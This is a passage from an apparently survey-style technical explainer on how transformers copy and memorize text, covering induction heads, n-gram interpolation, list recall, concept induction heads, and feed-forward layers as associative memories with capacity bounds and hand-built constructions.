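The circuit needs two layers of attention. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, the first "ax" and the second "w" initially have no information in common, so a single layer cannot match them. A head in the first layer can find the earlier "w", since the two tokens are the same, but the value it reads there carries information about "w", not about the token that followed. Head 1 in the first layer of GPT-2 is one such head. The circuit does not need feed-forward layers. The same study removed them from a small two-layer network with one head per layer,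 which had to recall the label that had gone with an item.

### Finding the heads in a trained model

In the small version of GPT-2, previous-token heads appear in earlier layers than induction heads, as the mechanism requires. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) includes heads in layers 2 and 4 among the previous-token heads and heads in layers 5 and 6 among the induction heads. The labels depend partly on the cutoff used. An earlier study named four induction heads, and only two of them are on the newer list.

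The usual test gives a model a random series of tokens twice in a row. Grammar and training data don't help predict the second copy, so the model has to use the first. For each head, researchers measure how strongly it attends from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first (prefix matching), and how much the head's output raises that following token's score (copying). *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applied both criteria to the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and seven met both.

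Components other than these seven heads may also do some of the copying in that model. According to Barez and colleagues, analyses with sparse autoencoders suggest that induction involves many interacting features across layers. The two-head circuit may be the simplest version of a process that larger models spread across more components.

### When one token is not enough

A match on one token often doesn't determine what comes next. In "A B … A C … A", the keys at B and C both reflect the predecessor "A", so they get the same score and the head raises B and C equally. This happens constantly in ordinary text, where a word like "the" is followed by a different word almost every time. It would also happen to "waxwing" if the prompt contained another word whose first token is "w".

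When a token has been followed by different tokens earlier in the text, the tokens before it can help predict which comes next. In "X A B … Y A C … Y A", the last "A" follows "Y", as does the "A" before "C", so "C" is a better guess than "B". *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) explains how two layers of attention can use this. In the first layer, several heads copy earlier tokens to each position, one from one place back, another from two places back, and so on. Each position then holds its own token and the k tokens before it. In the second layer, a single head compares the end of the text with the tokens before each candidate for the next token. The last token must match the one just before the candidate, the second-to-last must match the one two places before the candidate, and so on.

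Every agreement adds an amount to the candidate's score, β₁ for the most recent token, β₂ for the one before it. Softmax turns these sums into exponentials, so the predicted probability of a token m is

P(m) = (sum of e^score over earlier positions holding m) / (sum of e^score over all earlier positions).

If β₁ = β₂ = 3 in the example, C matches both tokens and gets a weight of e⁶ ≈ 403, while B matches only "A" and gets e³ ≈ 20. If we ignore the positions that match neither token, which have a weight of 1 each, C gets 95% of the probability and B gets 5%.

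If the β values are very large, only complete matches affect the output, and the head just counts which tokens followed the exact context before. This works poorly for long contexts, since most of them have never occurred before. With moderate values, partial matches keep some weight, so they determine the prediction when the prompt contains no complete match, without any separate rule. The n-gram models that preceded neural networks handled rare contexts in much the same way, by mixing the counts for long and short contexts (interpolation). In the classical version, called Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, the designer fixes the proportions in advance, whereas in the transformer they depend on which matches the prompt contains. The transformer also gives weight to matches with a gap, where an older token agrees but the latest one doesn't.

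Many models also place a special marker at the start of every text, and the head can attend to that too. The marker contributes the same small probability to every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had already seen each of them α times. When only complete matches count, the prediction becomes

(n(m) + α) / (N + α|V|)

where N is the number of times the context has occurred, n(m) the number of times m followed it, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. With five possible tokens and α = 1, a single earlier sighting of C after this context gives C a probability of 1/3 instead of 1. A single precedent is weak evidence, and the marker keeps the model from trusting it completely.

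To see whether training produces such a circuit, D'Angelo and colleagues trained networks on sequences generated from random rules over five tokens, in which the next token depended on the previous two. The networks, including a standard two-layer transformer with a feed-forward part, developed first-layer heads that copied from one and two places back. In one set of tasks, where contexts with the same latest token tended to have similar continuations, the second layer attended to both complete and partial matches. In those tasks, the networks whose matching weights could be read directly gave the latest token more weight than the older one. A hand-built version in which only β₁ and β₂ were trained predicted as well as the fully trained networks. These sequences are much simpler than English, so the results show what an induction circuit can learn, but not what the heads of a large language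 model compute.

This kind of matching does not depend on where units begin and end. It treats "a|w|ax", which straddles two words, the same way as "w|ax|wing". It could still make a word look like a unit when judged only by the model's predictions, because once "waxwing" has appeared in the prompt, the model will confidently predict the rest of the word from its first token.

### Recalling a list

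Psychologists test memory with lists of unrelated words. Around the time other researchers were describing induction heads, Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) adapted this method to language models in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*. In their texts, Mary writes down a list of nouns, takes a break and reads the list again. The second list has the same nouns in the same order, the same nouns in a new order, or new nouns. They measured surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to each noun, and averaged it over every noun but the first.

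When a list of ten arbitrary nouns was repeated, the surprisal of the nouns in GPT-2 fell to 2% of its first value. A noun with a surprisal of 15 bits the first time would have 0.3 bits the second time, a probability of about 81%. Surprisal fell only to 58% when the second list had the same nouns in a different order, and to 96% when it had new nouns. The model therefore retained which nouns had occurred and predicted them in their original order. These results changed little with the number of nouns (three to ten) or the length of the intervening text (26 to 435 tokens).

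Human short-term memory, by contrast, gets worse as a list grows, so people recode the list into fewer items. A transformer copying from its prompt has little need to do this, because it still has the hidden state of every earlier token in its context window.

Attention was essential to the result. When the team shuffled the rows of GPT-2's query and key matrices, the surprisal of a repeated list of related nouns rose from 3% to 90% of its value when the list first appeared, and the order of the nouns no longer affected it. An LSTM, an older kind of network that must carry the past forward in a fixed-size state, retained little more than the list's general topic, and only over a short gap.

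The team also trained transformers of different depths on Wikipedia articles. The one- and three-layer models recalled the nouns to a modest degree but were insensitive to their order. In the three-layer model, surprisal fell to 85% of its first value whether or not the order had changed. Sensitivity to order emerged with six layers and was clearer with twelve, where surprisal was about 5% lower for the original order. The mechanism predicts the one-layer result, because a single layer can find an earlier noun but cannot link it to its successor. However, three layers should be enough to do both. The deeper models also had more parameters, and Armeni and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count.

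Later work suggests that too little training text was a large part of the problem. In *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024) tested the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on about 300 billion tokens. When a list of three nouns was repeated, its surprisal fell by nearly 100% in every model above 31 million parameters and by about 80% in the two smallest. Even the 14-million-parameter model did far better than the earlier three-layer model, which had 44 million parameters, though it was tested on shorter lists.

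The Pythia models acquired this ability suddenly. In the larger ones, recall began to improve after about 1 billion training tokens and levelled off at about 4 billion. Induction heads also typically form suddenly, early in training. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that a simple equation predicts when the heads form from the batch size (the number of texts in each training step) and the length of those texts, regardless of model size. Whether they form at all depends strongly on how often pairs of adjacent tokens recur in the training data, and on how reliably the first token in a pair is followed by the second.

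Recall in the 2024 study was also better towards the end of a list. In the model with 70 million parameters, surprisal fell by 62% for the first noun and by 95% for the last. N-gram matching would produce this pattern, because more of the text has matched by the end of the list. Token matching fits less well with the finding that, around the time of the sudden change, all the models recalled concrete nouns, such as "whisky", better than abstract ones, such as "oneness". This advantage had mostly gone by the end of training, except in the two smallest models.

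The evidence so far links list recall to induction heads only by resemblance. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested the link in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* by removing heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their prompts contained several lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model had to copy the last list. With all its heads, the model moved from one letter to the correct next letter with a probability of 0.98. This fell to 0.28 without the 50 heads that scored highest for induction, and to 0.90 without 50 randomly chosen heads.

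The same team gave models 500 common words in random order, followed by one word from the middle of the list. Most of the models then gave their highest probability to the word that had come next in the list, but that probability was low. With no heads removed, it was about 7% in the base version of Gemma 2 and 0.1% in that of Llama 3.1. A single repeated word is poor evidence that the list is starting again, so the low probability isn't a failure of memory. In the letter task, by contrast, the prompt already contained examples of lists followed by copies. Induction heads supply a candidate for the next word, and the rest of the model influences how much probability it gets. In most of the models, removing random heads made the correct next word more likely, so some of these heads may normally suppress copying.

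People who are free to recall a list in any order tend to move from one item to a neighbour on either side, with a mild preference for going forward. The models favoured only the next word. An induction head finds a token by matching the token before it, so it moves only forward through a sequence.

Two details weaken the causal evidence. In base Gemma 2, the model with the strongest preference for the next word, removing 100 random heads lowered the probability from 7% to 0.5%, almost as far as removing 100 induction heads did. Also, the induction scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.31 and varied little, as though almost every head gave a third of its attention to the token after the match. This is hard to reconcile with the seven heads that passed both tests in the same model, so some of the 50 heads removed may have had other main functions.

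### A second route for whole words

Token-by-token copying cannot explain translation. The French for "potatoes" can take four tokens (p|ommes|des|terre) and the English two (pot|atoes), so copying the tokens of one does not produce the other. Feucht and colleagues propose a dual-route model in which transformers have two kinds of induction head. Token induction heads copy the next token, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name, which detokenization has already gathered at its last token. The name "dual-route" comes from a theory of reading in which people can sound out a word or go directly to its meaning. After a brain injury, one patient who could no longer sound out words read "canary" as "parrot".

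To find the two kinds of head, the team built prompts from a run of random tokens, a word such as "waxwing", a line break, the same random tokens again and the first token of the word. The prompt thus ends in "w". The team then patched a single head's output, at the token just before the final "w", into a run with nothing but other random tokens before the line break. A head's concept copying score is

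average of [ P(ax) with the patch − P(ax) without it ]

over 1,024 names and terms, measured after the final "w". The position that receives the patch comes one step too early for this. Its own task is to predict "w". If the head's output there makes "ax" more likely at the next step, it presumably contains information about more of the word than its first token.

For the token copying score, the team replaced the word with random tokens and measured how much the probability of the next token rose at the patched position. They did not use the probability of "w" to identify concept heads, because either kind of head could raise it.

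A head might also raise the probability of "ax" by copying several tokens at once, whether or not they form a meaningful unit. When the team measured the effect on the second token of random sequences, the largest effect of any head was at least three times smaller than for real names and terms, so what the concept heads carry seems to depend on meaningful units. Even for real names and terms, the effects are small. In Llama 2 7B, one head scored about ten times higher than any other, but it raised the probability by only about a tenth of a percentage point (a score of 0.0011). The scores are useful for ranking the heads but show little about how much the model depends on them.

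When the model is about to copy "windowpane", split into window|p|ane, its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". In Llama 2, the token copying score correlated with attention to the next token (r = 0.63), and the concept copying score with attention to the last token of the word (r = 0.44). To find "ane" from the preceding word "the", a concept head needs the key at "ane" to reflect the token three places earlier. A head that looks back one place cannot provide this information, so concept heads must rely on some other way of recording what came before a word.

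### Removing one route

The team tested four models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Each prompt contained a list of ten numbered words and then a second list that stopped after its last number. Depending on the task, the second list gave English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalized versions or copies of the words. Another task used random tokens instead of words. The team then ablated the highest-ranked heads of one kind.

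In Llama 2, removing the token induction heads ruined the copying of random tokens but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Removing the concept induction heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy English words after either removal, since it can do so by token or by meaning. The contrast was weaker for single-token words but remained, so the number of tokens in a word does not fully explain it.

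Without its 32 strongest token induction heads, Llama 2 began to paraphrase. Asked to repeat a sentence by Vladimir Nabokov, it changed "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines", left out "not without pleasure" and moved a phrase to the end. Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. This closely resembles the patient who read "canary" as "parrot", but the team chose the number of heads to bring out the effect, and not all samples were clean paraphrases. OLMo 2 wrote that the narrator had reread the poet's lines, when in the original he had reread his own comments. Given a plain list of words to copy, Llama 2 made up sentences containing them.

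Translation provides the best evidence that the concept heads carry meanings. The team took the outputs of 80 concept heads on a prompt that translated a Spanish word into Italian, and patched them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama 2 then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. Patching another group, called function vector heads, changed the output language but kept the meaning. The two groups overlap, since the top-ranked head is the same in both for each of the Llama models.

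These results are relevant to two properties of a chunk. A concept induction head copies a single code for a whole word from one place in the text to another, and the code is independent enough of the tokens that the model can output the word in another language. The model can also reuse this code in a new context. But the experiments covered only words and names, so they don't show that one head can carry a sentence or a list in the same way.

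### Where the routes overlap

In the two Llama models, the highest-ranked token-copying and concept-copying heads were mostly different. Across all heads, the two copying scores were uncorrelated in Llama 3 and negatively correlated in the other three models. Some heads, however, do both kinds of copying. The third-strongest token copier in Llama 2 also attends to the last tokens of words, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether token or concept.

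The top concept heads and top token heads overlapped more in OLMo 2 and Pythia. In OLMo 2, removing concept heads also damaged the copying of random tokens. In Pythia, removing token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, which depended on concept heads in the other models. With 32 token heads removed, Pythia paraphrased the Nabokov sentence much less well than the other models did. With only 16 removed, it copied the sentence almost word for word.

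The team has no firm explanation for Pythia. The two kinds of head may separate only gradually during training. Some of OLMo 2's best concept heads scored highly for token copying earlier in training, as though they had started as token heads and changed their function. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion, so its heads may have had too little training to separate. But OLMo 2 was trained on twice as much text as Llama 2 and its heads still overlap more, so the amount of training cannot be the only reason.

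## How feed-forward layers store what comes next

An induction head can continue "w" with "ax" only if "waxwing" already stands in the prompt. The first time the word comes up, the weights have to supply the continuation, and about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights belong to its feed-forward layers. In matrix form such a layer computes

FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

where x is the hidden state, the rows of K are the neurons' input vectors and the rows of V are their output vectors. The function f turns each neuron's dot product with x into its activation. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone.

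Suppose one row of K has a large dot product with the hidden state after "w|ax", and the matching row of V points towards the output vector of "wing". The neuron with these two rows then raises the score of "wing" whenever the text reaches "w|ax". In the comparison with a key-value memory, the row of K is the key and the row of V is the value.

### What sets a neuron off

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues looked for such keys and values in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 4,096 neurons, for a total of 65,536. The team picked ten neurons per layer at random, ran the model over its training text and collected the 25 passages that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that at least three of those passages shared.

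They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". Another, in layer 13, responded to text that broke off inside a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were a shared last word or phrase. From layer 10 on, shared topics were more common. Deleting the last token of a passage also lowered the activations less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

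To read the values, the team multiplied each row of V by the model's output matrix, as the logit lens does with a hidden state, and noted the highest-scoring token. They compared it with the token that followed in the passage that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess from a vocabulary of about 270,000. Agreement was much higher for some neurons. The top token for one neuron in layer 15 was "part", which correctly continued 92% of that neuron's top 50 passages, such as one ending in "owing in large". The top token for a neuron in layer 16 was "line", which was correct for 84%, including a passage ending in "ship of the".

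Neurons like these, which resemble entries in a table of phrases, are exceptions. Even in the best layers, more than 96% of the neurons failed the comparison. The comparison is strict, because a neuron may promote a group of plausible words and miss the one that followed, and the lower layers may use an encoding that the output matrix cannot decode. The study did not switch neurons off to see whether the predictions changed.

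Geva and colleagues' own measurements show why single neurons explain so little. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any neuron in it. When a neuron's top prediction did match the layer's, the predicted token was a very common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the input was shorter than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may hold only very common patterns and that the layer combines many neurons to produce everything else.

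Later work on capacity supports the same conclusion. Each neuron in that model has 1,024 weights in K and 1,024 in V, so storing one fact per neuron would take 2,048 weights per fact. Trained models use far fewer. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MLPs are Hebbians* that any account in which individual neurons hold the facts implies less efficient storage than trained models achieve. A better account has to let many facts share the same weights.

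### Many pairs in one matrix

Associative memory, an idea from the neural network research of the 1960s and 1970s, does this. To store one pair, a cue vector e and an output vector u, it forms their outer product u eᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of e. To store many pairs, it adds the outer products together:

W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + u₃e₃ᵀ + …

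Multiplying W by a cue should return the output stored with it. The score of a candidate output u is its dot product with the result, and the candidate with the highest score is the retrieved output.

Take a matrix that stores the second words of city names, with only two numbers per vector:

- "New" = (1, 0) goes with "York" = (0, 1).
- "Los" = (0, 1) goes with "Angeles" = (1, 0).

The sum of the two outer products has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying this matrix by the vector for "New" gives (0, 1), so "York" scores 1 and "Angeles" scores 0. For "Los", the scores are reversed. Recall is perfect because the two cues are at right angles, which makes their dot product zero.

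Now add a third pair, "San" = (0.8, 0.6) with "Diego" = (0.8, −0.6). No third vector in two dimensions can be at right angles to both of the others. The rows of the matrix become (0.64, 1.48) and (0.52, −0.36), and the scores are:

| Cue | York | Angeles | Diego |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.52 | **0.64** | 0.20 |
| Los | −0.36 | **1.48** | 1.40 |
| San | 0.20 | **1.40** | 1.00 |

The matrix now answers "Angeles" every time. "New" overlaps with "San", so it also calls up 0.8 of "Diego", and "Diego" resembles "Angeles" and points away from "York". In general, the score of an output u for the cue e₁ is

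(u·u₁)(e₁·e₁) + (u·u₂)(e₂·e₁) + (u·u₃)(e₃·e₁) + …

The first term is the signal from the right pair, and the other terms are interference from the other pairs. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) uses a similar example with three pairs to explain why a memory of limited size makes mistakes even when it has seen all the data.

If feed-forward layers work like this, a memorized sentence is a set of separate pairs, each linking the state after a stretch of text to the next token. These pairs are stored in the same weights as pairs from every other text, and pairs with similar vectors interfere with each other whether or not they come from the same sentence. Nothing in the memory itself makes links stronger within a passage than at its edges.

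### How many pairs fit

Real models have thousands of dimensions, where overlap is much less of a problem. Two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions typically have a dot product of around 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, rely on this near-orthogonality to treat a transformer's weight matrices as associative memories. They also proved that training produces such memories. If the cue and output vectors stay fixed, each step of gradient descent (the standard training method, which repeatedly nudges the weights to reduce the error) adds a weighted sum of outer products to the matrix. The weight for a cue and a possible next token is proportional to

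(how often the token follows the cue) − (the model's probability for it).

If "wing" always follows a certain cue and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the training step adds the outer product of the cue and "wing" with a weight proportional to 0.8. It also subtracts the outer products of the cue and the tokens that the model rated too highly. The changes shrink as the predictions improve.

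A rough calculation shows how many pairs such a matrix can hold when all the vectors are random and every cue has its own output. An unrelated pair interferes in proportion to its overlap with the cue times its overlap with the candidate output. Each overlap is about 1/√d, so the pair contributes about 1/d. The contributions have random signs, so N of them add up to about √N/d. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, that is 0.1, against a signal of 1 for the right output. The highest score among the 9,999 wrong outputs is about four times the typical size, or 0.4, which is still well below the signal. With 100,000 pairs, the typical interference is 0.32 and the highest wrong score is about 1.4, so most recalls fail.

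Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved estimates of this kind in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. A d × d matrix can store N one-to-one pairs if d² is larger than N by logarithmic factors, and a plain sum of outer products is enough to achieve this. For a feed-forward layer with m neurons, the condition is the same with m × d in place of d². In both cases, the number of pairs that can be stored grows almost in proportion to the number of weights. They also proved that no storage method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

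Cabannes and colleagues found a much lower limit, about d pairs instead of d². The two results are compatible because Cabannes and colleagues studied a setting where many cues share a few outputs. If 10,000 cues share five outputs, each wrong output has about 2,000 stored pairs of its own. Each of these pairs interferes if its cue overlaps with the one being looked up, so it contributes noise of 0.03 instead of 0.001. Their combined noise is about 1.4, more than the signal. Next-token prediction lies between the two cases, since a word like "of" follows many different contexts and "wing" follows few.

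Because the matrix has so little room, it matters which pairs it holds. Cabannes and colleagues assumed that cue frequencies, like word frequencies, follow a power law, with the x-th most common cue occurring at a frequency proportional to x^(−α). If each pair is stored with a strength equal to its frequency, common pairs drown out rare ones, and the error falls only as d^(−(α−1)/2α). If roughly the d most frequent pairs are stored at equal strength and the rest are left out, the error falls as d^(−(α−1)), the best rate that random vectors allow. For α = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as many dimensions with the first scheme and twice as many with the second.

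The plain sum is not the best matrix, even for one-to-one pairs. In the example with three cities, the matrix with rows (−2, 4) and (−0.5, −1) recalls all of them. For "San" it gives "Diego" 1.24 and "Angeles" 0.8, and for "Los" it gives "Angeles" 4 and "Diego" 3.8. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated how much the best possible matrix can hold. In the limit of large d, the maximum number of pairs p satisfies

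p log p / d² = 1/2

which for d = 1,000 would be about 46,500 pairs in a matrix of a million weights. They derived it for a version of the problem in which each cue has its own separate set of rivals, and another team has since proved it for the original version. The trained matrices in their simulations held somewhat more than the formula predicts, because the limit applies slowly as d grows.

With the plain sum, the scores of the correct outputs vary widely, so some are far higher than they need to be while others fall below the best wrong output. The optimal matrix puts them all just above the highest scores of the wrong outputs. This makes the matrix harder to take apart, because its weights no longer consist of one recognizable outer product per stored pair.

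### Combinations of tokens

So far each cue has been a single vector. A feed-forward layer that completes "waxwing" has to respond to "w" and "ax" together, and attention delivers them as a sum of vectors in one hidden state. A matrix W treats each part of a sum separately, since

W(a + b) = Wa + Wb.

It can therefore only add its output for a to its output for b and, as Bietti and colleagues point out, cannot give the combination a separate output.

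No matrix used as a linear memory can produce the right answer for all four of the door descriptions "still open", "not shut", "not open" and "still shut". The first two mean the door is open, and the last two mean it is shut. A linear memory gives each description a score by adding one number for its first word to one for its second, and the answer is "open" if the score is positive and "shut" if it is negative. The scores for "still open" and "not shut" must therefore have a positive total, and the scores for "not open" and "still shut" a negative one. But this is impossible, because both totals add up the same four numbers, one for each word.

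Many factual questions don't have this problem. Nichani and colleagues studied facts that consist of a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", where different relations never share an answer. In a linear memory, "France" can add one point to the score of every answer stored for France, and "capital" can add one point to every capital. Only Paris gets two points, so the memory returns Paris. A transformer can store such facts this way in its attention layers alone. The method fails when an answer fits both words separately but not together, as with the door.

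A neuron with ReLU can respond to a combination of words. If it receives 1 for "not", 1 for "open" and a constant bias of −1, its activation is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. Its output vector can then point to "shut". This is the simplest form of a key–value neuron, and it needs a separate neuron for each combination.

Storing the combinations across many neurons is more efficient, and it also relies on a nonlinearity. Suppose the vectors for the four words all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A memory stores the four two-word sums, each with its answer. The sum for "not open" has a dot product of 2 with itself, 1 with "still open", 1 with "not shut" and 0 with "still shut". In a linear memory, the answer "shut" scores 2 + 0 and "open" scores 1 + 1, a tie. If the memory squares the dot products first, "shut" scores 4 + 0 and "open" still scores 1 + 1.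 Squaring increases the exact match more than the partial ones, and higher powers widen the gap further.

Nichani and colleagues built their feed-forward memory on this principle. Its first layer has random weights, which give each input its own pattern of activity across all the neurons. The second layer links those patterns to the outputs, so the overlap between two inputs contributes only its k-th power. When k = 3, an overlap of 0.1 between different inputs shrinks to 0.001, while an exact match stays at 1. Garcia and colleagues designed a memory that uses the square of the overlap. Each neuron multiplies the input's dot products with two random vectors, and the output weights are again a sum of outer products, with each fact's pattern of activity as the cue.

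They also proved that any feed-forward layer of the usual kind is equivalent to such a memory, after a rescaling that evens out the patterns of activity. The theorem holds for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, paired with whatever the layer outputs for them. It would be true even of a layer with random weights, so it cannot show which facts a given layer has learned. In this memory, the key is the pattern over all the neurons rather than a single neuron, which fits the earlier finding that a layer's prediction usually differs from that of every individual neuron in it.

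In a working transformer, attention passes the feed-forward layer an imperfect mixture that contains traces of irrelevant tokens. Garcia and colleagues tested the effect of this by placing feed-forward layers of different sizes behind an attention layer that had to pick one relevant token out of a string of irrelevant ones. The smallest layers that recalled every fact from clean inputs still made errors behind attention, so the most compact memory was not the most useful. Recall became reliable only when the right answers led their rivals by a clear margin, rather than just ranking first.

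### Writing the weights by hand

These theorems show what a feed-forward layer could do, but not how trained ones arrange their facts. One way to test an explanation is to write the weights without training and see whether the result holds as many facts as a trained layer. Two researchers tried this in 2026 on a task that requires pure memorization. The input is a pair of tokens and the output is a label. The pairs and their labels are chosen at random, so knowing one fact doesn't help with any other.

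They first trained a one-layer transformer, and then many versions of it with parts removed, to find how many facts each could learn. The feed-forward layer mattered most by far, accounting for about half of the facts. Attention was unnecessary, since a version that added a vector for the first token to a vector for the second did as well or better. Fixed attention, with equal weight on both tokens, also beat learned attention, although learned attention can do everything that fixed attention can. The experiment therefore measured how many facts the network learned in training, which may be fewer than it could store. Normalization helped in most versions, and the other choices made little difference.

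They then enlarged the full transformer and a bare version with only token vectors, one layer of ReLU neurons and an output matrix. The two stored similar numbers of facts at every size. Their capacity grew roughly as d²/log d, where d is a width that all the network's dimensions grow in proportion to. This is the expected rate, because the number of weights grows as d² and the information needed to specify one label grows as log d.

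The hand-written weights for the bare network mark the right label by keeping its neurons at zero. Each label has a different set of neurons, though the sets overlap because the network has too few neurons to keep them apart. The input weights are all 1, 0 or −1, chosen so that every pair with a given label leaves all of that label's neurons at zero. Each neuron has a negative weight to the labels it belongs to, so the right label scores exactly 0 and a wrong label scores less than 0 if any of its neurons is active. The network makes a mistake only when all the neurons of a wrong label are also at zero. Zero is a convenient signal because ReLU turns every negative input into exactly zero, whereas active neurons would have to reach equal strength for a fair comparison.

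When 90% of the answers had to be right, this network's capacity grew with size at about the same rate as that of trained networks, but it stored about 9.7 times fewer facts. When every answer had to be right, it fell further behind as the networks grew. When the researchers kept the hand-written input weights and trained only the output weights, the network stored about 3.5 times fewer facts than fully trained networks by either standard. At the 90% standard, training the output weights therefore narrowed the gap by a factor of 2.8, and the remaining factor of 3.5 must come from the input weights.

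Unlike the hand-written network, the trained networks seemed to mark a label by which neurons were active, not by which were silent, and their weights were spread over a wide range of values instead of three. The hand-written network's capacity grows in the same way as theirs, but its mechanism is probably different. According to follow-up comments on the study, AI agents have since found better hand-written solutions, so the gap in capacity may now be smaller.

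### A perfect table that training probably never finds

If the layer has one more neuron than the vocabulary has tokens, a much simpler design stores every possible pair without error. It assigns one neuron to each possible first token. The first token sends a large negative number to all of these neurons except its own, which silences them. The second token sends each neuron a positive number equal to 1 plus the label for that neuron's token followed by the second token. Only the first token's neuron passes its number on. The extra neuron always has an activation of 1.

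Suppose the tokens are p, q and r and the labels run from 0 to 3. The pair "p r" has label 2, "q r" has label 0 and "r r" has label 3. For the input "p r", the activations are:

| Neuron | From first token p | From second token r | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| q | −100 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
| r | −100 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 |

The selected neuron has the value v = 3. Without the added 1, a label of 0 would look the same as an inactive neuron.

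The output weights now have to turn the size of v into a choice of label. Every token neuron has a weight of 2(c + 1) to label c, and the neuron that is always on has a weight of −(c + 1)². The score of label c is therefore

2(c + 1)v − (c + 1)² = v² − (v − (c + 1))².

Since v² is the same for every label, the label with c + 1 closest to v scores highest. With v = 3, labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 score 5, 8, 9 and 8, so the correct label, 2, scores highest.

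Storing a million facts with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens would take 1,001 neurons. The second token's weights store all the facts, with one label per weight. The researchers think this is close to the theoretical limit.

They nevertheless doubt that trained models do anything like this. In this design, only two neurons are active for any fact, whereas the Wikipedia model had hundreds active in every layer. That model also had 4,096 neurons per layer for a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens, so it could not have given each token its own neuron. The design would also be hard to use with the noisy inputs that attention supplies. Neighbouring labels differ by only 1 in the value of a single neuron, so an error of more than 0.5 produces a wrong answer, however many labels there are.

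*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical construction. Its layer maps each cue to a compressed version of the output vector, which a final matrix then expands. Half of the input weights are random and act as gates on the neurons. Once these are fixed, the other input weights can be found just by solving a system of linear equations. For the same number of facts, this construction needs 5 to 150 times fewer weights than that of Nichani and colleagues, and the number of weights grows with the number of facts at the same rate as in trained layers. Dugan and colleagues also got transformers to use these layers for recall, but found that packing more facts into a layer made it harder to use.

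In preliminary tests on the task with random pairs, an adapted version of this construction stored more facts than either the hand-written or the half-trained network, but far fewer than trained networks. The two researchers did not adopt it because it requires solving a large system of equations exactly, which seemed to them unlike anything gradient descent would arrive at.

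## How training writes long sequences into the weights

Training changes the weights slightly with each passage, whereas a designer setting them by hand can store every fact at once. The network then trains on millions of other texts before the same passage comes up again, if it ever does. Whether a long sequence ends up in the weights therefore depends on how much each exposure adds and how much of that remains after training on the texts in between.

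### Random strings

Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 100,000 random strings to measure how much each reading of a string adds. They ranked the strings and drew the one of rank k with a probability proportional to 1/k. Word frequencies in a language roughly follow the same pattern, known as Zipf's law. Some models had twelve layers, like the small GPT-2, and others had one. The one-layer models trained on about 20 million draws, so the most common string came up about 1.7 million times and the rarest about 17 times.

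The threshold for memorization, 90% of bits correct, is stricter than it looks because a model can't predict a string's opening bits. If it has memorized 10,000 equally likely strings, it needs about 13 bits to identify the current one, and it will get about half of those wrong. Even with perfect recall, it would therefore score about 93%.

The models memorized the strings roughly in order of rank, so the highest rank a model had reached gave an estimate of its capacity. That rank grew in proportion to the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). By this estimate, a one-layer model with a million parameters holds about 5,000 strings and a twelve-layer model of the same size about 10,000. At 100 bits per string, that is 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter. Using many narrow attention heads instead of a few wide ones made little difference.

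### Learning to memorize

The rarer strings needed fewer presentations than the common ones. The model memorizes a rare string later in training because the string takes longer to come up often enough, and the team suspected that each presentation had more effect by then. When they switched to a new set of strings after 40,000 steps, accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start, which supported this suspicion. The new strings had nothing in common with the old ones, so the models must have learned something about storing strings in general. Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorization. After the switch, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some strings from a single presentation.

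The same data give an estimate of how quickly the ability grows. Let r(t) be the number of bits of a string that one presentation stores at training step t, and R(t) the sum of r over all steps up to t. If the string of rank k comes up with probability p(k), the model has stored about p(k)R(t) bits of it by step t. It finishes memorizing the string at the step τ(k) where this amount reaches the string's length, N:

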